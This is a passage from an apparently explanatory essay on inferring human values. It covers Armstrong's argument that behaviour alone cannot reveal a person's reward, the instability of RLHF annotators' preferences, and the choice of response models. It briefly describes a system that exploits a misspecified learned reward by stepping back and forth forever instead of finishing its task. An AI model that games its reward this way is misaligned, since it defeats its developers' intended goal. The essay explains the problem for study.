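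Armstrong's simplest example is the assumption that "stated regret is accurate", with regret now in its everyday sense. Under this assumption, Nora's "I shouldn't" means that walking on has a higher reward for her than eating. That rules out the indifferent explanation, in which neither is better, and the greedy one, in which eating is better. But the anti-greedy explanation is still possible. In it, walking on has a reward of 0 and eating has a reward of −1, so Nora's regret is accurate.

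The learner could rule out the anti-greedy explanation by also assuming that an action people never regret isn't a mistake. Nora locks her front door every night and has never regretted it, but under the anti-greedy explanation this is a mistake too. The drawback of this second assumption is that the learner can no longer recognise mistakes that nobody notices.

Stated regret can also mislead. Someone may say "I shouldn't" only to be polite to the stallholder, or the regret may depend on the situation, as Joe's regret about the cake did. A learner can make exceptions for politeness and context, but each exception is another normative assumption.

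Armstrong's anchoring cases show how much people rely on such assumptions without noticing. In the standard experiment, people offer more for a product after hearing a high random number than after a low one. Armstrong then imagines a vendor who insults some buyers and compliments others, and bets that compliments would raise the offers. In a third version, participants know that the exchange and their decisions will be broadcast to the world.

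The buyer's offer could change by the same amount in all three versions, say from $10 to $15. Armstrong calls the change a bias when a random number causes it and perfectly rational when the world is watching, with the private compliment somewhere in between. These judgements depend on what the observer thinks a buyer could reasonably care about. Armstrong concludes that rationality is "mainly a theory about what doesn't matter, or about what shouldn't matter".

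A reader of the essay commented that someone who greatly enjoyed anchoring on random numbers might happily pay extra for the experience, as for any other pleasure. This person's purchases would look the same as those of someone with an anchoring bias. We call the behaviour a bias because we believe that people don't care about anchoring on random numbers, and this belief doesn't come from their purchases.

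### Checking statements against more statements

Developers could instead ask people to label their statements as lies, half-truths or honest remarks, and then train the learner to discount the unreliable ones.

Armstrong objects that the labels are themselves human statements. A person who can mislead by saying "I am not racist" can also mislead by adding "I am telling the truth in the previous statement". Using different people as labellers means using some people's biases to judge other people's. If 80 of 100 labellers decide that Nora's "I shouldn't" is sincere, the learner has observed 80 more human actions, and a degenerate pair can explain each of those too.

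This regress is less serious for statements about facts. A camera recording can show that a suspect lied about being at home, and a learner can use such cases to find out what lies look like. No recording can show what Nora really wants, so a database about values ultimately has to rely on what somebody says.

Armstrong doesn't think such a database would be useless, but he expects hideous failures in unusual cases. He would rather have people first choose the emotions and personal narratives they consider important, train the system to recognise those, and only then let it interpret people's answers and ask its own questions. He admits that this is still learning from human answers, but he prefers it because people rather than the system would choose the categories. That seems sensible, although he also admits that other people or cultures might choose different ones.

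### Replies to the theorem

One reply is that the argument about simplicity would also imply that a preference for simplicity is no help in finding the laws of physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain the history of the universe by initial conditions and laws. A degenerate explanation could put the entire history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. By the reasoning applied to Nora, this would be almost as simple as the simplest explanation. But the true laws and initial conditions may well be the shortest description of the history. If so, the degenerate explanation is slightly longer, because it has to contain that description. The sensible explanation of Nora might likewise be the shortest description of her behaviour.

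This objection somewhat weakens the conjecture, but it doesn't affect the first theorem or the regret bound, since neither involves simplicity. An explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest available. An explanation that is "almost as simple" as another can also be far less probable. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so 200 extra bits would make a degenerate pair's probability negligible.

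The best answer is the argument about information. A program for the sensible pair yields both Nora's policy and a detailed account of her mistakes. It must be longer than a program that yields only the policy, unless a short calculation can derive the account from the policy. Nobody has found such a calculation, which is evidence for the conjecture but not a proof.

The reversed signs are also a problem for the reply. In physics, reversing both signs would be harmless because the predictions stay the same. But an assistant keeps Nora's reward and discards her planner, since there is no point in copying her weak will. This removes the planner's minus sign and leaves the one on the reward. Preferring the simpler version offers little protection, because the two versions differ by a short instruction, and which one is shorter may depend on the programming language.

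Even if one explanation were the simplest, people might reject it. For example, the simplest explanation might be that Nora loves doughnuts, likes to sound health-conscious and is perfectly rational. This accounts for both what she eats and what she says, without a theory of when her willpower fails. Some people would accept it, but those who insist that she is struggling with temptation are relying on something besides simplicity.

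Another proposal challenges the theorem's equal treatment of planners. Its "evolutionary prior" gives a higher probability to planners that are better at achieving their goals, on the grounds that such planners are more likely to exist. To measure how good a planner is, the learner averages the reward the planner would earn over many randomly chosen reward functions.

Suppose that at the stall, eating has a reward of 1 and walking on has a reward of −1, or the reverse, with equal probability. The greedy planner always gets 1, the indifferent planner always eats and so averages 0, and the anti-greedy planner always gets −1. If these are the only candidates and each planner's prior probability is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, where the score is its average reward, their prior probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9% respectively.

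The prior therefore makes the indifferent and anti-greedy explanations less likely, but it favours the greedy explanation over the sensible one, since a weak-willed planner earns less than a greedy one at the stall. A preference for simple rewards would have to offset this advantage. The prior is also a normative assumption that people are generally good at getting what they want, and it is least reliable for people with addictions or persistent bad habits. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the related idea that apparent biases were rational in the environment where humans evolved. They reply that this assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which is certainly false.

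Perhaps the learner should examine the person's internal reasoning instead. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where this would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been betting as if he holds it. Alice calls. She may want the money and think Bob probably doesn't have those cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his confidence means he does. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. If her thinking ran on readable code, the learner could see whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

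But this works only if the parts of the code mean what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain don't have names. Armstrong also describes a device that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, after which it presses another. Anyone can read its entire program, but the program doesn't settle whether the switch overrides what the device wants, frees it to do what it wanted all along, or changes what it wants.

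The most encouraging objection is that people widely agree about one another's mistakes. Almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias, and most of Nora's colleagues would probably describe her in the same way. If the theorem ruled out such agreement, it would be flawed.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem also applies to people, so people who agree about what someone wants must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong compares the way people attribute preferences with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which is treating something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. The purpose of Armstrong's stance is instead to work out someone's preferences so that others can satisfy them. People adopt this stance so easily that their conclusions feel like observations.

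This objection does not change the mathematics, but it makes the outlook much better, because the missing assumptions exist and people share many of them. Developers can therefore try to build them into a learner. However, people do not agree on all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which common answers violate a standard axiom of rational choice. The participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued with them.

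### What an assumed planner makes possible

In practice, researchers usually assume a planner. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences from behaviour. Both fields assume that people choose actions to maximise their expected reward. Even under this assumption, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, which Rawat and Rust count among the foundational challenges both fields still face.

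Assuming that people choose with rough competence can be good enough for a narrow task. Rawat and Rust describe a project that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, including how they trade distance against traffic, hills and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Drivers make mistakes, but it is implausible that they choose the worst route available, so the assumption is probably safe here.

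An observer can infer much less under a weaker assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still finding out what to do, and assumes only that the person's average shortfall against the best policy approaches zero over time. In general, an observer can then infer only the person's preferred action in each situation. If Nora were such a learner and settled on doughnuts, the observer could conclude that doughnuts are her favourite, but not whether she would rather have a bagel or an apple when doughnuts have sold out.

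The paper obtains stronger guarantees by assuming a specific formula for how often the person chooses each option. But following that formula exactly would require the person to estimate rewards perfectly, and the paper acknowledges that this doesn't capture the limits of human rationality. Even under the weaker assumption, if Nora says "I shouldn't" but is still eating a doughnut every morning after many years, the observer has to conclude that she prefers to eat it.

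## Whether the person asked has a stable preference

The argument about Nora assumed that she had a reward function and was about whether her behaviour could reveal it. Under premise 3, an annotator who picks one answer over another has a settled preference between them and would choose the same way next week. People without such a preference usually choose anyway, because the task requires it, and their choices look like everyone else's in the data.

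In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should test this premise before they work out how to combine people's answers. They draw on sixty years of survey research and psychology, which suggest several ways for an answer to mislead:

| Problem | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion and answers because somebody asked | Scoring a chatbot's "Hi there!" out of 100 |
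| Constructed preference | The person forms a preference on the spot from whatever the question makes salient | Praising a neutral answer as balanced one day and marking it down as evasive the next |
| Measurement artefact | The answer comes from the task or the interface, for example from confusion or haste | Giving a high score to a reply that merely repeats the question |
| Differing readings | People have settled preferences but understand the question differently | Taking "helpful" to mean informative, comforting or practical |

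Developers can only discard a non-attitude, since it contains no information about what the person values. A constructed preference contains some information, but the preference may change when the question is reworded. Developers can address measurement artefacts with a better task and differing readings with clearer instructions.

### What surveys and experiments found

Philip Converse described non-attitudes in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used a survey that asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several questions, people's answers in one year poorly predicted their answers in another. On one of these, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the answers looked as if a small group had fixed opinions and everyone else was answering at random.

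Researchers found that answers shift markedly when a survey offers "don't know" as an option. Some annotation forms don't allow a tie. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-step scale from Anthropic's early work that had no midpoint, so annotators with no opinion still had to favour one answer.

The classic evidence for constructed preferences comes from gambling experiments. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each bet separately. One bet might offer a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the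 first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this every time they had chosen the safer bet.

No single reward function fits both answers, because the choice implies that the safer bet has the higher reward and the prices imply that the long shot does. A reward model trained on people's comparisons could therefore rank two options in the opposite order from a model trained on the same people's scores.

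Describing the options differently can have a similar effect. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to fight it. The question had two versions, which described the same outcomes in different words. In one version, 72% preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. In the other, the certain programme was described as one under which 400 people would die, and only 22% chose it.

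Because the wording moved most people in the same direction, collecting more votes on either version wouldn't correct for it.

Developers could try to detect such effects by asking annotators for their reasons, but people often don't know what influenced them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). People compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by differences they thought they saw in the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

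In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice, but sometimes they used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and some explained in confident detail why they preferred a face they had just turned down. This failure to notice swaps is called choice blindness. In later work, people's false beliefs about which faces they had chosen affected their subsequent choices, which is hard to explain if they were simply consulting a fixed preference.

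### Choice blindness with AI answers

Wu repeated the experiment with chatbot answers. Fifty people from the crowdworking site Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers and explained some of their choices on a separate page. For four of each person's choices, this page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one about the planet Venus. The next page showed the other explanation, which claims that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

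The other explanations were more mixed. In 42 of the 200 cases, the person's reasons matched the swapped answer, as in the Lucifer example. In 69 cases, they matched the person's original choice, although the person hadn't objected to the swap. Another 71 explanations were too vague to match to either answer ("Good response. I like it"). So when people missed the swap and gave a specific reason, it fitted their original choice 62% of the time. Many of them probably had a reason for choosing and paid little attention to the page that followed.

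The explanation page also showed only one answer, which made a swap harder to notice. The experiment is good evidence that developers can't rely on annotators to catch errors in the record of their own choices, but weaker evidence that the choices were unstable, because nobody had to choose between the same answers again.

### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people express the same preference when asked again. Participants judged answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT, and ten of them returned after three days to judge some of the same pairs. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. When they had first called one answer "much better", they preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The remaining 32% includes cases where someone called the answers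 equal the second time, as well as reversals.

This was a small group, and even an exact figure of 68% would have at least two explanations. Ignoring ties, suppose people have a weak preference on every pair and pick their favourite with probability $p$ each time. Their two choices match with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which is 0.68 when $p = 0.8$. Now suppose instead that they have a fixed preference on 36% of the pairs and toss a coin on the others. Their choices then match in $0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$ of cases. In the first case, the Bradley-Terry formula describes people well. In the second, they have no preference on 64% of the pairs. Asking four times would barely help to distinguish the cases, because all four choices would match on 41% of pairs in the first and 44% in the second.

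People can be steadier than this on other questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pairs much later in the opposite order, no rating changed by more than one point. But similarity is closer to a matter of fact than preference is, and one point is a quarter of the scale's range.

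### Near-repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms

Most preference datasets never show an annotator the same item twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats in two datasets that contain some. In PRISM, people talked to several chatbots and scored the answers out of 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible), without seeing any AI answers.

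Ghafouri and colleagues found the near-repeats with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They paired prompts that the same person had rated if the prompts' similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of the differences in each dataset. 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

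Both figures include differences that a person with perfectly stable preferences might show. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers. In the other 71, the answers differed, so the person may have thought one was better.

The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms all come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judge that four of the seven differ in how harmful they are. In one of these pairs, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares pupils' grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps about them. Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to rate the second as more harmful. About 106 of the 240 inconsistent ratings come from these four pairs and differ in the expected direction. Under a finer classification in the same paper, which counts only large differences between equivalent prompts and clear differences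 in the wrong direction, 78 pairs of ratings (11.6%) are strongly inconsistent.

The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, compared with a pooled rate of 19.9%. The two can differ because people with more pairs count more toward the pooled rate but not toward the median. If one person is inconsistent on 10 of 100 pairs and two others are each inconsistent on 2 of 4, the pooled rate is 13% and the median is 50%.

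That can't be the whole explanation here. According to an appendix, only 26.55% of PRISM annotators had any inconsistent pair, so the median annotator would have none. The 56.4% seems to come from the same appendix's much larger set of 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of which were inconsistent. Since PRISM collects several chatbots' answers to one prompt, this set probably includes many pairs of different answers to the same question. Someone who scores a good answer at 80 and a bad one at 40 is doing what the task requires, so the 56.4% is poor evidence that the typical annotator's preferences are unstable.

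The individual cases are more convincing. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 in which the same person had scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored an accurate answer about burying a geocache at 89 and then 15. A third gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

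The classification depends on the researchers' view of which preferences are plausible. They labelled all 18 cases involving greetings and other routine exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. But an annotator might have scored the greeting relative to the other chatbots' greetings, which could explain why the scores differed. The 44 cases also don't show how common instability is, since the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores.

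In PluriHarms, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average rating was also lower for the second request, at 64.7 compared with 79.6, so its wording seems to have alarmed many people less.

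Another pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app, with one version mentioning a security researcher and the other coming from someone studying penetration testing. Between the two versions, 22.2% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points. This instability doesn't show in the averages, which were almost the same at 48.2 and 49.3.

The third equivalent pair was two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Both had an average rating of 6.2, and 89% of annotators rated them within 15 points of each other. Lambert claims that essentially none of the conditions for representing preferences by a single number hold in RLHF, partly because preferences drift and depend on framing. That claim seems too sweeping if most people give steady answers to easy questions.

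### Effects on majority verdicts and reward models

To see whether instability affects the overall result, Ghafouri and colleagues measured it differently. They compared how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of that annotator's ratings. Annotators below the median on this measure rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average than those above it. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive, so including them biases the average.

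But ratings within a theme can vary for good reason, because Li and colleagues deliberately included requests that range from harmless to clearly harmful. An annotator who rates five requests about self-harm at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 may be distinguishing carefully between them, while one who rates all five at 95 may not be reading closely. By this measure, the second annotator looks more consistent. Ratings near 100 also have little room to vary, which could partly explain why low variation goes with high averages.

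The researchers then simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each request and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of the annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 requests, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. The paper presents its headline figure of 18.6% as the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, but the figure seems to combine both counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Removing only the less consistent half would flip the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%.

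The paper doesn't report how many verdicts would flip with a random half of the annotators, so even the smaller figure is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues also aimed to take 64% of their requests from the middle three of eleven harm levels. Votes on such requests are often close, so a small change in the panel can reverse the majority. Verdicts would probably flip less often in an ordinary mix of requests.

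Ghafouri and colleagues didn't retrain a reward model and leave open whether filtering would improve one. Wu provides some indirect evidence by training reward models on comparisons with some labels deliberately swapped. With 10% of labels swapped at random, the model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. The average difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving at about 16% wrong labels in a small model and about 33% in a larger one.

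In Wu's experiment, errors on close pairs did the most damage. Swapping the 30% of labels with the smallest reward differences nearly eliminated the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest differences left it largely intact. This is a concern because people seem to be least consistent when their preferences are slight. But Wu reversed every label in the group, and a person choosing at random would still pick the better answer half the time, so ordinary instability should be less harmful than this experiment suggests.

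### Noise, inattention and cost

Some researchers might accept these inconsistencies but reply that richer noise models can handle them, for example by giving each annotator and each question a separate error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but object that they treat different kinds of problem as if they differed only in the amount of noise. An answer from someone with no opinion contains no information about values, whereas a constructed preference can be informative as long as the wording stays the same.

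This objection is more persuasive as a criticism of the data than of the models. A rich enough model could represent people with no opinion separately from people with weak preferences, but it would need data that distinguish the two groups. Annotators normally judge each pair once, under one wording, and even a second judgement may not be enough, as the 68% example shows.

A related reply, that inconsistencies average out in large datasets, is partly right for pure non-attitudes. Suppose that 75% of people with an opinion prefer A to B, and that 40% of annotators have no opinion and choose at random. A then wins $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 65\%$ of the votes. The fitted difference in reward falls from 1.10 to 0.62, but A still ranks higher. Averaging does not remove framing effects like the one in the disease problem, where the wording reversed the majority. Constructed preferences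 are therefore a more serious threat to the ranking than non-attitudes, although non-attitudes may look worse in individual cases.

The annotators may merely have been inattentive, which is harder to rule out than Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. They say that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, but give no figures. They also argue that inattention wouldn't explain why inconsistency depends on the type of content, but it might, since people are probably least attentive when scoring a greeting. The 100-point change on the reactor prompts could also be a slip. Distinguishing inattention from a non-attitude would require asking the annotators again under conditions that encourage care. Ghafouri and colleagues do find that demographic and psychological traits hardly predict who will be inconsistent, so developers couldn't solve the problem by screening for particular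 kinds of people.

Testing for instability can be inexpensive. For a job with 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. They recommend leaving at least 20 other items between the first and second showing, so that people don't answer from memory. Adding an "unsure" option would also help, provided annotators don't lose pay for using it.

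### Why consistency does not prove validity

An annotator can pass every repetition test and still be answering a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a mole that has changed shape. One answer advises seeing a doctor this week, and the other reassures them that most moles are harmless. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean comforting may choose the second answer every time, however the question is worded and whichever answer comes first. The annotator has a real and stable preference for comfort, but the developer wanted to know which answer would help the person deal with the mole.

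Filtering by consistency would keep this annotator, but it might remove another who cares about both the person's health and their peace of mind and wavers because the answers serve these aims differently. Weighting annotators by their reliability carries the same risk. If the annotators who remained after filtering agreed more often, they might share a reading of "helpful" that the developer never intended. The developer could uncover the misunderstanding by interviewing annotators about how they understood the word, or by asking them to rate accuracy, comfort and practical value separately.

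## How people turn what they want into an answer

Suppose an annotator has a stable preference for accurate answers. To recover that preference from clicks, a learner must know how the annotator turns it into clicks. The learner's assumption about this is its response model, and Premise 4 is that this model is right. As Nora's case showed, the learner can't avoid assuming some response model. Researchers have tried several, and the same clicks can imply quite different rewards depending on which one the learner uses.

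### Noisy rationality

The Bradley-Terry formula is a special case of noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing option $c$ from a set $C$ is

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}.$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best option. If two options have rewards that differ by 1, the person picks the better one 50% of the time when $\beta = 0$, 73% when $\beta = 1$ and 99% when $\beta = 5$. The Bradley-Terry formula is the case with two options and $\beta = 1$.

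Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify the Boltzmann formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average, the Boltzmann formula is the response model that fits this fact and assumes the least about anything else. This argument is good when we know nothing more about people's mistakes, but it is weaker when we know, for example, that the wording of a question pushes most people the same way.

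The formula contains $\beta$ and the reward only as a product, so a careless person with strong preferences and a careful person with weak ones give the same answers. If all the feedback is of one kind, a wrong $\beta$ changes the scale of the reward but not the order of the options. A wrong $\beta$ matters more when a learner combines several kinds of feedback, because each kind's $\beta$ determines how much weight it gets when they conflict.

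### Feedback as a choice from a set

Jeon and colleagues extend the formula from comparisons to almost any feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a "reward-rational choice", meaning an approximately rational choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed them. The learner needs to know what the options were and which robot behaviour each stands for, since only behaviour has a reward.

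With a comparison, the options and what they stand for are obvious. With an off switch, the person can press it, which stands for the robot staying where it is, or do nothing, which stands for the robot carrying on. The learner can therefore infer from a press that the person would rather have the robot stop than do what it was about to do. People tend to praise or scold a robot relative to what they expected, so a scolding implies that the behaviour was worse than expected, but not necessarily bad.

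The meaning of an instruction depends partly on what else the person could have said. A robot facing some water can wade through it, walk round it or stand still. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still, but Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who wanted the robot to do nothing would have said so.

Suppose the owner can say either "Do not go into the water", which fits walking round and standing still equally well, or "Do not move", which fits only standing still. The behaviour the owner wants has a reward of 1, any other behaviour has a reward of 0, and $\beta = 4$. An owner who wants the robot to stand still expects a reward of 1 from "Do not move" and 0.5 from "Do not go into the water", so they say the latter only 12% of the time. An owner who wants it to walk round says "Do not go into the water" 88% of the time. If the robot initially considered the two wishes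 equally likely, it should be 88% confident that the owner wants it to walk round after hearing "Do not go into the water".

The same reasoning goes wrong if the learner is mistaken about which options the person had. A shopper who wants the cheapest coffee finds only the $7 brand on the shelf and buys it. A robot that believes the $3 and $5 brands were also there will infer that the shopper likes paying more. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) identifies this as the most extreme kind of error, because the true reward ranks the person's choice last among the options the learner thinks were available, so the learner updates towards the opposite of that reward. Comparisons largely avoid the problem because the annotator sees both options. The risk is greater with feedback such as a missing thumbs-down, since the user may not have noticed the button.

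### Reward collected or distance from the best

Even when the options are clear, people can compare them in different ways. Christiano and colleagues' annotators compared short clips of a robot or a game. The standard response model assumes that such annotators compare the clips by partial return, the total reward within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead compare the clips by regret, which is how far each one falls short of the best possible behaviour.

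If nothing happens by chance, a clip's regret is

$$V(\text{start}) - \left[\text{reward collected} + V(\text{end})\right],$$

where $V$ is the highest total reward still obtainable from a given position. Suppose each step costs 1 and the goal is five steps away. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it.

| | Two steps towards | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
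| Best total from the start | −5 | −5 |
| Reward collected in the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Best total from where the clip ends | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

If people compare the reward collected, the clips are equal and the votes should split 50:50. If they compare regret, the probability of choosing the first clip is $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or about 98%. Most people would presumably choose the first clip.

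Knox and colleagues give another example, in which one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip ends before the impact, so it contains no penalty and has the higher partial return.

They also asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to compare clips from a delivery game, and report that regret predicted the answers better than partial return did. Policies trained on those answers also performed better when the learner assumed regret. But the regret model requires people to recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which they concede is less plausible where people lack expertise. For example, an annotator who doesn't know where the goal is can't tell that one clip leads away from it.

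For chatbots, the two models often coincide. When both clips start from the same point and run to the end of the task, with no element of chance, their regrets differ by exactly as much as the rewards collected. Comparisons of two complete answers to one prompt are usually treated as meeting these conditions. The models differ again when an annotator judges one turn of a longer conversation, because a clarifying question may earn little reward itself but leave the assistant in a much better position to help. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses comparisons of whole courses of behaviour instead of short clips, partly to reduce this problem.

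### What the wrong response model infers

Suppose people judge by regret, and 98% choose the clip with two steps towards the goal over the clip with two steps away. A learner that models their choices as comparisons of the reward collected will fit a difference of 4 between the clips, or 2 per step. It will assign a step away 2 less reward than a step towards, although every step has a true reward of −1.

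*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this mistake is often harmless. The learner has learned the advantage of each action, which is how much worse it is than the best action available. If the learner scores a step towards the goal at 0 and a step away at −2, a system that maximises its total score will go straight to the goal. The system may even learn faster, because each score directly shows whether the step was right. The paper offers this as an explanation of why the standard assumption works so well in practice even though it describes people poorly.

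But comparisons of clips of equal length determine only the difference of 2 between the scores. Scores of 1.5 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step back fit the answers just as well, and with those scores a step towards the goal followed by a step back earns 1. The system can repeat this forever, whereas reaching the goal ends the game, so it earns the most by stepping back and forth. A developer who knew that the scores were advantages could avoid this by having the system always take the step with the highest immediate score, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which step that is.

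A learner that made the opposite mistake, assuming regret if people in fact compared the reward collected, would fail to learn the goal. People would split 50:50 between walking towards the goal and walking away from it, so the learner would infer that the two decisions are equally good.

A learner that correctly assumes partial return can still learn the wrong reward. The true reward here is −1 per step, but a reward of +1 per step would lead to the same answers, and a system trained on it would avoid the goal to keep walking. Adding a constant to the reward matters in this case because the system can choose how many steps to take, whereas it was harmless when the system chose among single answers to the same prompt. Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based answers don't have this ambiguity and that they determine which behaviour is best, given unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips.

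When results depend on chance, comparing outcomes can also fail to show which action is better. In an example from the same paper, a safe action yields 0 and a gamble yields either a prize or a loss of 10, with equal probability. Someone who compares outcomes without error will prefer winning to the safe result and the safe result to losing. They will give these answers whether the prize is 11, which makes the gamble worth taking, or 9, which doesn't. Someone who sometimes made mistakes would be more informative, because how often they erred would show how large the differences in value were. Someone who compared the two actions instead of their outcomes would directly reveal whether the gamble was worth taking.

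### Changing the answers to fit the model

When a response model fits people's answers poorly, developers usually look for a better model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to influence people to give answers that fit the model.

Participants learned a delivery game in which each move had a reward of -1, a coin +1 and reaching the destination +50. They then compared pairs of clips. Because the researchers had taught everyone the reward function, they could check how well the answers fitted a response model and how good a reward function a learner could recover from them. The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group that they steered towards partial return or regret.

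The first method was to display each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. This shows how far people can be steered, but it isn't possible in real training, where nobody knows the true reward. The second method was to teach people to calculate the number and have them practise. A variant then tested them on a different game. The third method was only to reword the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

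| Method | People per group | Steering towards partial return | Steering towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | Better fit (p < 0.01), better learned reward | Better fit (p < 0.01), better learned reward |
| Training | 10 | Better fit (p < 0.01), worse learned reward | Better fit (p < 0.01), better learned reward |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Better fit (p < 0.01), better learned reward | No clear change in fit, better learned reward |
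| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly better fit (p < 0.05), better learned reward | Fit not significantly better, better learned reward |

The results for fit are clearer than those for the learned reward, which the researchers judged by eye from performance curves. The tests also seem to treat each answer, rather than each person, as a separate observation, so with nine or ten people in a group, a few people's habits could account for much of an effect.

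Training people to use regret didn't carry over to the second game. The researchers suspect that the calculation tired these participants, who reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because people in the control group already followed the regret model more closely than people trained in partial return followed the partial return model.

In another experiment, the researchers added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. Rewording the question didn't make people's answers fit either target model significantly better. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, but it significantly shifted their answers towards regret. Developers evidently can't assume that a question will have its intended effect.

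### Better measurement or coached answers

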